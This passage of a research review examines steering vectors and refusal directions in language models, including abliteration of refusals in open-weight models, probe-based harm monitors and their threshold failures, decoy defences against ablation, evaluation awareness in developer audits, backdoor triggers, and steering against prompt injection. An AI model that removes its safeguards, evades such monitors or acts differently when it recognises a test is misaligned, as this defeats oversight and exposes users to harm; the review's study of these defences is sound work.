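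Bas and Novak also used a different outcome, the average trait score of the steered answers, whereas steerability measures how much the preference changes. A chat model that is already agreeable will score high on agreeableness even if the vector does nothing. Trait scores also fell again at high strengths, and a long vector would reach that point sooner, so averaging over strengths could hide a real relationship.

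Finally, success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to writing, as with Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector. Steering can also work in writing when it does poorly on multiple-choice questions. The dataset on preferring immediate rewards is among the nine least steerable in Braun and colleagues' ranking, yet Panickssery and colleagues' vector for that behaviour more than doubled the rating of written answers. They had rescaled their vectors to a common length, which would have helped a short one. A measure could therefore predict the choice of letter very well but predict the effect on written answers poorly.

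These explanations are compatible, and the published results don't show which matters most. Someone could find out by computing the SNR for Bas and Novak's 50 vectors and comparing it with how fast the trait score rises at low steering strengths. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 overview, criticized researchers for often not testing new steering methods on the datasets used in earlier work. This makes disagreements like this one harder to resolve.

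### Whether better geometry would improve steering

The correlations don't show that a developer could improve steering by raising agreement or the SNR, as both teams acknowledge. Braun suggests that agreement and steerability may have a common cause: the model represents some behaviours along one coherent direction. Dataset quality could be another common cause. If each question tests something slightly different, the activation differences will scatter and steering will be weak in any model, which would fit Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability carries over between models.

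Braun and colleagues came closest to an experiment on this when they compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. In one version, they put an instruction before each question telling the model to show or avoid the behaviour, and left the answer blank. This made the differences from individual pairs agree much more closely. In most datasets, a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. But steering was only slightly more reliable, with 29% of test questions moving the wrong way, compared with 33% for the original prompts, and the average effect was smaller.

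This is probably because the instruction adds the same component to every difference, which raises agreement even if the component has little to do with how the model chooses an answer. Agreement can therefore predict which behaviours will respond to steering when the prompt format is fixed, but raising it by changing the format does little to improve steering. However, all the test questions used the original format, which may have put the other vectors at a disadvantage.

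The seven versions also gave quite different vectors, with the cosine similarity between pairs of versions ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 when averaged over the datasets. But behaviours that were easy to steer with one version tended to be easy to steer with the others. This again suggests that how well steering works depends more on the behaviour, or the dataset that defines it, than on the exact direction.

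### Steerability and ordinary behaviour

Steerability measures how much a model's average preference changes per unit of steering strength, regardless of what the preference is without steering. Suppose the average preference for a power-seeking answer is −5 + 2λ in one model and 5 + 2λ in another, where λ is the steering strength. Both models have a steerability of 2, but without steering, the first gives the power-seeking answer to a typical question less than 1% of the time and the second more than 99% of the time.

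The activations behind these measures don't show how the model behaves before steering either. Researchers fill in both answers themselves, so good separation shows only that the model represents the two answers differently, which it could do regardless of which one it would have chosen. Power-seeking could have a high SNR in a model that never seeks power, and a developer would still have to ask the model questions to find out whether it does.

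## Tests in which activations and behaviour come apart

A model can stop refusing harmful requests while its activations still separate them from harmless ones almost perfectly. Most of this separation seems to come from pretraining, and some of it from the wording of the prompts, so it is poor evidence that safety training is still working. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can detect, researchers have to change the activations and see how the answers change, although this test can also be misleading.

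### Models that have lost their refusals

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove a chat model's refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines six models from four families that were fine-tuned in this way. The models refused 91–100% of a standard set of harmful requests before the fine-tuning and at most 6% afterwards.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on each original model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the damaged model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was between 0.892 and 0.997, depending on the layer and the training run. Across all six models, it was between 0.750 and 0.995. The probes could therefore still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in models that now answered nearly everything.

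Models that never had safety training separate the prompts almost as well, so this result doesn't mean that some of the safety training survived. Fresh probes on three base models reached 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat versions. To predict the next word, a base model has to represent what a text is about, whether or not it refuses anything. Even a classifier that used no language model and only counted the words in the prompt reached 0.834 to 0.846.

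The probe's lead over word counting is probably smaller than in these figures. Lee and colleagues tested the fixed probe on its training prompts, changing only the model, but tested the word counter on new prompts. In Llama, when they tested both on new prompts, the probe scored 0.824 to 0.942 and the word counter scored 0.813.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made the comparison harder by rewording prompts so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. They tested 15 models. At the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had found a harmfulness signal separate from refusal, a linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.809. Classifiers trained on general-purpose text embeddings of the same examples scored 0.794 and 0.811. At the last token before the answer, a monitor based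 on the activations caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while at the same false-alarm rate the models themselves refused 32%. But the monitor largely followed each model's own decision to refuse, so it would tend to miss the harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse, which are the ones a developer most needs it to catch.

Other models show the same gap between recognising harm and refusing. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also found that harmfulness was readable in base models, but the feedforward networks of the chat versions promoted refusal more strongly, and more specifically on harmful prompts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a probe on Codestral-Mamba 7B, a code-writing model, separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, although the model rarely refused anything. Amplifying its refusal direction turned the text to gibberish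 before it produced any refusals, because the model had little tendency to refuse that steering could strengthen.

### Why AUROC can stay high while a threshold fails

Because AUROC measures only ranking, it doesn't change when all the scores shift together. Suppose two harmful prompts score 5 and 4, two harmless ones score 2 and 1, and the detector flags anything above 3. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful prompts score 2 and 1 and the harmless ones −1 and −2. The harmful prompts still score highest, so the AUROC is still 1. But no prompt scores above 3, so the detector flags nothing and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing.

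Lee and colleagues' probes gave similar results. With the original threshold, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. Accuracy tended to be lower where the scores had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

In the example, lowering the threshold to 0 would fix the detector, but a developer would need to know how far the scores had moved. Lee and colleagues tried to work this out from harmless prompts alone, by choosing a new threshold that only 5% of them scored above. On new prompts in Llama, this raised the average of the detector's accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts from 60% to 71%. The new threshold partly repairs the detector but does not make the model refuse.

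Ordinary updates can cause the same problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that after developers updated the underlying model, the probes' rankings of inputs held up, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms no longer gave that rate. The shift was smaller when the model being updated had already been through chat training than when it was a base model. Resetting the threshold restored the false-alarm rate only if the harmless inputs came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold. The paper recommends checking a probe at the threshold in use after every update.

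Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, show that a model can pass both behavioural tests and a fixed probe and still be easy to push into compliance. They present this as proof that it can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### Refusals that depend on the form of the prompt

Activations and refusal can also fail to match in a model with undamaged weights. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave 108 sets of prompts to Qwen3.5-VL 27B, with each set putting the same proposition in three forms. The model refused 29.6% of the direct statements, 8.3% of the questions, and 19.4% of the questions followed by "Yes". Adding "Yes" makes the message endorse the proposition again, so if refusal depended on the meaning of the whole message, the model should have refused that form about as often as the direct statement.

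A simple classifier could use the activations at any of the model's 64 layers to tell the three forms apart. At layer 1, it presumably detects little more than differences in punctuation and wording. A direction computed from refused and answered prompts did not predict refusal with an AUROC above 0.95 until layer 31, and it reached 0.996 to 0.998 in layers 50 to 55. How well the forms separate therefore does not show at which layers the activations predict refusal.

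Xu and colleagues then changed the activations in 13 cases where the model refused the direct statement but answered both other forms. In the question with "Yes", they replaced the layer 52 activations of the last 21 tokens with those from the direct statement, and the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. They also divided the difference between the two sets of activations into a part that pointed along the change from statement to question and a remainder. The first part restored refusal in 11 cases and the remainder in none. When they removed the refusal direction from the first part, it restored refusal in only one case.

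In a separate measurement on 105 samples, "Yes" reversed 63% of the drop along the refusal direction that the question had caused. Many prompts may therefore have stayed just short of the point where the model refuses, which would explain why "Yes" isn't enough.

These are selected cases in one model. A swap so late in the network copies in the result of nearly everything the model has computed about the direct statement, so the swap shows that the difference at layer 52 matters for refusal, but not which features of the prompt produced that difference.

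Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested how the answer format affects refusal, using WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer in its own words, it refused some of these questions most of the time. When told to give only a letter, it almost never refused those same questions, and it answered them correctly about as often as the others. A multiple-choice score therefore measures what the model knows but doesn't show whether the model would refuse to explain the answer.

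Here, similarity to the refusal direction tracked whether the model refused rather than whether the question was hazardous. Questions that Llama usually refused in open form had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 in that form, but only about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Ordinary harmless prompts scored 0.03 and plainly harmful ones 0.34. A monitor using only this direction would have rated the hazardous multiple-choice questions as harmless. In Qwen3 8B, the difference was much weaker and noisier.

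Epifantsev and colleagues think choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. To test this, they removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to those letters' scores in Llama. The probability of "I", which begins nearly all of Llama's refusals, rose from under 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads had almost no effect.

A more mundane explanation is that removing the heads lowers the scores of the letters, which raises the probability of every other token, including "I", because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. Removing random heads wouldn't lower those scores, so it is not a good control for this. The removed heads also lie in roughly layers 24 to 31, too late to explain why the refusal direction was already weak at layer 11. In Qwen, removing the heads did not bring refusal back. The result on prompts is more solid. The answer options alone left the probability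 of "I" at about 50%, and the instruction to give only a letter cut it to about 5%.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The activations for harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as the conversations went on, mainly in the middle and late layers, and using the full conversation separated them better than using the latest message alone. So these attacks don't seem to work by keeping signs of harm out of the activations. The harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with a refusal-related direction, which would help explain how a model could comply even when its activations distinguish harmful conversations from benign ones.

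Husieva and Alvarez call their results correlational, and the results are also hard to interpret. Their refusal-related direction is the difference between successful and failed attacks, which may reflect things other than refusal. They also suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. If so, the wording would become easier to separate, and rising separability would be expected.

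### Information that is present and information that later layers use

A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that later layers use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed testing for use by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this with activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another to see whether they are enough to change the answer.

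The clearest example of information that is present but doesn't lead to refusal comes from models that loop through the same block of layers several times. An operator can save money by running fewer loops, without changing any weights. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects safety. The table shows percentages for one of the models tested, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally runs four loops.

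| Loops | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8 | 62.2 | 30.6 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 77.5 | 3.8 | 87.3 | 4.6 |

With two loops, the model kept 89% of its accuracy in maths but answered five times as many harmful requests. Yet a probe could identify harmful requests almost as well after one loop as after four (AUROC 0.967 versus 0.986). The refusal direction took longer to form, and after one loop its cosine similarity with the final refusal direction was only 0.486.

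To test whether the models use the final direction, Azizi and colleagues removed it with all four loops running. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in a larger model. Adding the direction after one loop raised Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusals from 32% to 91% on harmful requests and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones. In the other two models, it raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts. The missing direction therefore explains most of the lost refusals in at most one model, even though harmfulness was readable in all three.

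*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in ordinary runs of a model, where 62 of 200 harmful prompts scored as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. In a few cases, skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into compliance.

A model may also use information more for one behaviour than for another. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) experimented on the open model OLMo 3 7B, swapping larger and larger parts of the activations that represent moral content between matched requests. The effect on the model's moral judgments kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction could achieve. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. The model therefore used moral information to judge acts but mostly not to decide whether to refuse. The causal test covered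 only 42 pairs of requests, and in Llama 3.1 8B, refusal did seem to depend on broader moral content.

Even a direction that affects behaviour can contain much that the model doesn't rely on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into features. They ranked the features twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

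Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped as many as 27% of the answers. In the fairest comparison, which used sets of equal size, removing the shared features flipped an average of 10.5% of answers over five runs, compared with 5.9% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1.0% for random ones. The probe's own features were therefore less important to the model than the shared ones, but they still had an effect. Nearly all the flips checked went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve, so the features influenced the model's answers without making it more honest.

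### How interventions can mislead

We can learn from removing information only if the removal is complete and leaves everything else intact. A second copy of the information may remain if behaviour stays the same, and the edit may have damaged something unrelated if behaviour changes. Azizi and colleagues compared their added vector with a random one of the same length, and Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False". These checks help but can't rule out every side effect.

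Copying part of an activation from one prompt into another can create an effect that never occurs in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, but later layers don't use it. Raising the second coordinate would make the model refuse, but it is 0 for every prompt. The model therefore answers both harmful prompts, which are at (2, 0), and harmless ones, which are at (0, 0).

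We can now edit the harmless prompt's activation along the direction halfway between the two coordinates, replacing its component with the harmful prompt's. This moves the activation to (1, 1), and the model refuses because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The edit has activated a dormant pathway, although the direction appears to carry harmfulness to the refusal mechanism. Swapping the whole activation reveals this, because it gives (2, 0) and no refusal. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this comparison to identify edits whose effects exceed what the network itself produces.

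Even a sound intervention shows only how the network works at the time of the test, because further training can change which layers a behaviour depends on. Lee and colleagues could restore refusal in their damaged models by copying in the original model's activations at a single, sufficiently deep layer. In Llama, this began to work at about layer 15 of 32. They then tried to protect refusal in all six models by freezing every layer up to the depth at which copying began to work, but fine-tuning still reduced refusal to 3% or less. In Llama, the layer at which copying restored refusal had moved to 27 or 28.

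Freezing made the answers less harmful in all six models, partly because they often warned that a request was illegal without explicitly refusing it. In Llama and one other model, freezing also kept refusal close to its original level when the training data contained only a few harmful examples. It could therefore protect a company against customers who accidentally upload some harmful data, but not against someone who wants to remove the refusals.

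## Observations of released models and developers' audits

Outside controlled experiments, the most visible use of refusal directions is removing them from open-weight models. Thousands of these altered models are in circulation, and tests on four model families suggest that such models can keep most of their other abilities. Developers also examine activations when they audit their own models, partly to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

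### How many altered models circulate

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing model weights, have "abliterated" in their names. A count by name includes repackaged copies of the same model and misses altered models with other labels. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July 2026, based on three labels. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000. The three counts use different definitions, so they don't show a trend.

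Lin and colleagues' models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, but about 11% of all the downloads were of Mistral 7B v0.1, a base model that had no safety training to remove.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a more detailed survey, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 mergers with other models and 178 datasets for removing safety training. The originals include models that people fine-tuned to comply and models from which they removed a refusal direction. A language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy, so the error rate is unknown.

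People published about 89 original models with refusals removed each month before a tool called Heretic automated the process in late 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Heretic accounted for a little over half of the new models, and other or unidentified methods accounted for roughly 150 a month, so production may have been growing anyway. By November 2026, other people had already published altered versions of nine of the ten original models that *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* studied.

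Deleting an altered model does little to limit its availability, because other users have often copied it already. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. One of these accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remain elsewhere.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or malware. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, when a program called Ollama was making such models easy to install and Heretic had not yet been released. Ease of use may therefore matter more than the number of models available, although the timing alone is weak evidence.

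Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 the company removed one model advertised for offensive hacking and left similar ones online. It did not answer questions about the difference.

### What the altered models can do

In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) removed refusal from models in four open-weight families and tested them as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, the original models refused 29% to 85% of the tasks, while the altered models refused 0% to 3%. General knowledge, hazardous knowledge and accuracy in using tools stayed largely the same. The altered GPT-OSS-120B completed 73% of the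 harmful tasks.

The model at the low end of the original range refused only 29% of harmful tasks, so it offered limited protection even before anyone altered it. Three of the four model families resisted indirect prompt injection about as well after the alteration as before. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 study of terrorist misuse, warns that removing refusal from the largest models may not work and can noticeably degrade them. An earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, which suggests that many of them still refuse some requests.

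Benchmarks may also understate the damage. Harabor and colleagues steered a different set of models and found that multiple-choice tests could miss harm to the models' written answers. Unchanged knowledge scores are therefore incomplete evidence that an altered model works as well as the original. The AgentHarm results are better evidence, because the models had to complete tasks to score.

### A decoy for the attacker

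A developer who wants to protect an open-weight model has to do so before release, since copies of an unprotected original will stay available. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, edits only a few neurons in each version, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it.

DDO exploits attackers' reliance on the difference in means. It leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a much larger signal, at right angles to it, to the activations for harmful prompts. The difference in means then points mostly along this decoy.

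Suppose that the first coordinate is refusal, and that harmless prompts are at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (1, 0). A decoy of size 10 moves the harmful prompts to (1, 10). The attacker's direction now has a cosine of only 0.10 with refusal. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit on this overlap. For a single decoy and a single attack direction, it is

overlap ≤ refusal signal / (decoy strength − everything else in the contrast)

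which gives 1/(10 − 1), or 0.11, in the example.

A small overlap doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses. Ablating the attacker's direction from (1, 10) leaves (0, 0), which removes the refusal along with the decoy. But if the attack removes the decoy in an early layer and the model computes refusal in a later one, the activation in the later layer is (1, 0). Ablating the attacker's direction there leaves (0.99, −0.10), so the refusal is almost intact. This may be why the decoys have to come before the layers that produce refusal, at least in models where only a few layers do so.

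Each edited neuron measures how far the activation extends along the refusal direction. Its output grows roughly with the square of this value when the value is large and positive, and stays close to zero when it is negative, so harmless prompts get a much smaller decoy. The researchers choose the decoy directions by gradient descent against a simulated attack. The defence depends on this step, since ablation on Llama 3 8B succeeded 85.1% of the time with no defence, 72.3% with random decoys and 1.8% with trained ones.

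The table compares DDO with defences that require training. ReFAT trains a model to withstand attacks on its activations. The last three columns give attack success rates. In repeated ablation, the attacker recomputes the direction after each removal, up to eight times, and the table shows the worst result. For automated weight editing, the table shows the result of the most successful of 200 edits.

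| Llama 3 8B | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Standard ablation | Repeated ablation | Automated weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8 | 85.1 | – | 88.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6 | 1.1 | 75 | 24.0 |
| RepBend | 98.4 | 4.8 | 58 | 1.3 |
| ReFAT | 60.4 | 4.4 | 60 | 85.3 |
| DDO | 91.6 | 1.8 | 65 | 18.0 |

DDO is about as good as the best trained defences against standard ablation, but much weaker than RepBend against automated weight editing. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many weights, which makes it harder to edit out. This can't be the entire explanation, because ReFAT is also a trained defence and gave almost no protection against the same tool. Repeated ablation defeats all of these defences more than half the time. (The DDO figure for that attack comes from a version with more varied decoys.)

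Standard ablation succeeded less than 10% of the time against DDO in all six model families tested, compared with 66.5% to 90.7% without a defence. Some trained defences did badly outside Llama, such as RepBend on Mistral 7B, where ablation still succeeded 81.0% of the time. However, the comparison probably favours DDO, because the researchers tried 30 settings for DDO and only three to five per model for the trained defences.

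The same difference affects the claim that DDO takes 30 to 450 times less computing time, which is based on a single run. One run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, so 30 runs take about an hour. One training run for circuit breakers takes just as long, while the other methods take 5 to 15 hours.

The tests also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model. Against PAIR, an attack that rewords the request, DDO did no better than the trained defences, and the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time.

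### Audits and awareness of being tested

Users of a closed model can't edit its weights, so they depend more on the developer's own tests. Developers publish the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Such a conclusion would be less reliable if the model could recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaved differently as a result.

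A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for such cases in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Some descriptions indicated that the audited model was aware of a test its own text never mentioned. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction rather than a true description, so they checked their findings with other methods.

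Anthropic has since tried to estimate how often this awareness matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

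cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% figure can't supply one. A model might behave better because it recognises a test, but it might also take a harmful action because it treats the situation as unreal. In the first case the audit would make the model look too safe, and in the second too dangerous.

Researchers can use steering to check whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. They suppress the direction associated with being tested, run the same scenarios again and compare the results. When Anthropic did this in 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

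An increase of this kind needs careful controls, because even vectors unrelated to safety can weaken refusal, and that alone might make a model behave worse. Researchers could steer with random vectors of the same length to measure how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in general. This would not rule out a specific effect on refusal, because a random vector has almost no component along any particular direction. To rule that out, they would also have to measure the original steering vector's component along the refusal direction, or check whether the model still refuses plainly harmful requests that don't resemble a test.

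### An attempt to switch off hidden triggers

Harabor and colleagues used steering on a different auditing problem, backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Someone could add a backdoor to a model while removing its refusals, and it would be hard to notice because removing refusals already changes the weights. Most models altered this way come from individuals, and some have been downloaded millions of times.

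Researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a steering direction from six questions used in Anthropic's earlier work on detecting backdoored models with probes. This direction worked no better than random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

Some results could have looked like successes if they hadn't been compared with random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

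The result fits Zou and colleagues' warning that a direction can work well for reading but poorly for control. It would be a clear example only if the same direction also detected the backdoors in these 16 models. Otherwise, the probe may have failed to transfer to them.

### Use in products

商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a startup called Abliteration that sells a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, for offensive hacking and security testing. The company says that the model keeps its reasoning and coding abilities, and that its models will not produce sexual material involving children or text about self-harm. Removing a general refusal direction would probably weaken those refusals too, so the company may rely on additional training or a separate filter.

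According to 10a Labs, the company Venice.ai commissioned a model that was fine-tuned and had its refusal directions removed. Other users had published 73 repackaged copies of it by March 2026.

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) use steering to protect agents from indirect prompt injection, with a design that could run in a product. They compute a direction from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the agent follows an instruction hidden in a document. They subtract this direction from the model's activations as it reads each token that a tool returns, and leave the user's request unsteered. The subtraction is always on, so the defense doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could fool.

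The defence reduced attack success on new examples from 21–100% to 0–17% across five open-weight models, and from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for this kind of attack. The models kept 93–100% of their performance on ordinary tasks, although performance fell further on tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. In the two models that the researchers tested most thoroughly, an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded about a quarter as often as without it.

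The defence was less effective when the attacker changed only a detail of a legitimate action, such as an argument the agent passes to a tool. It stopped 13 of 18 such attacks. A linear probe could detect the manipulation as the model wrote the argument, but not at the earlier points the researchers examined. None of the steering they tried removed the manipulation.

These are benchmark results, and only whoever runs the model can use CounterSteer, because it needs access to the model's activations. Anthropic says its protections against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5 include classifiers, which can work without changing the model's activations. It is an open question whether any large developer also steers its products for safety or trains them with activation losses. Outsiders can't tell from a model's answers, because a refusal looks much the same whichever method produced it.
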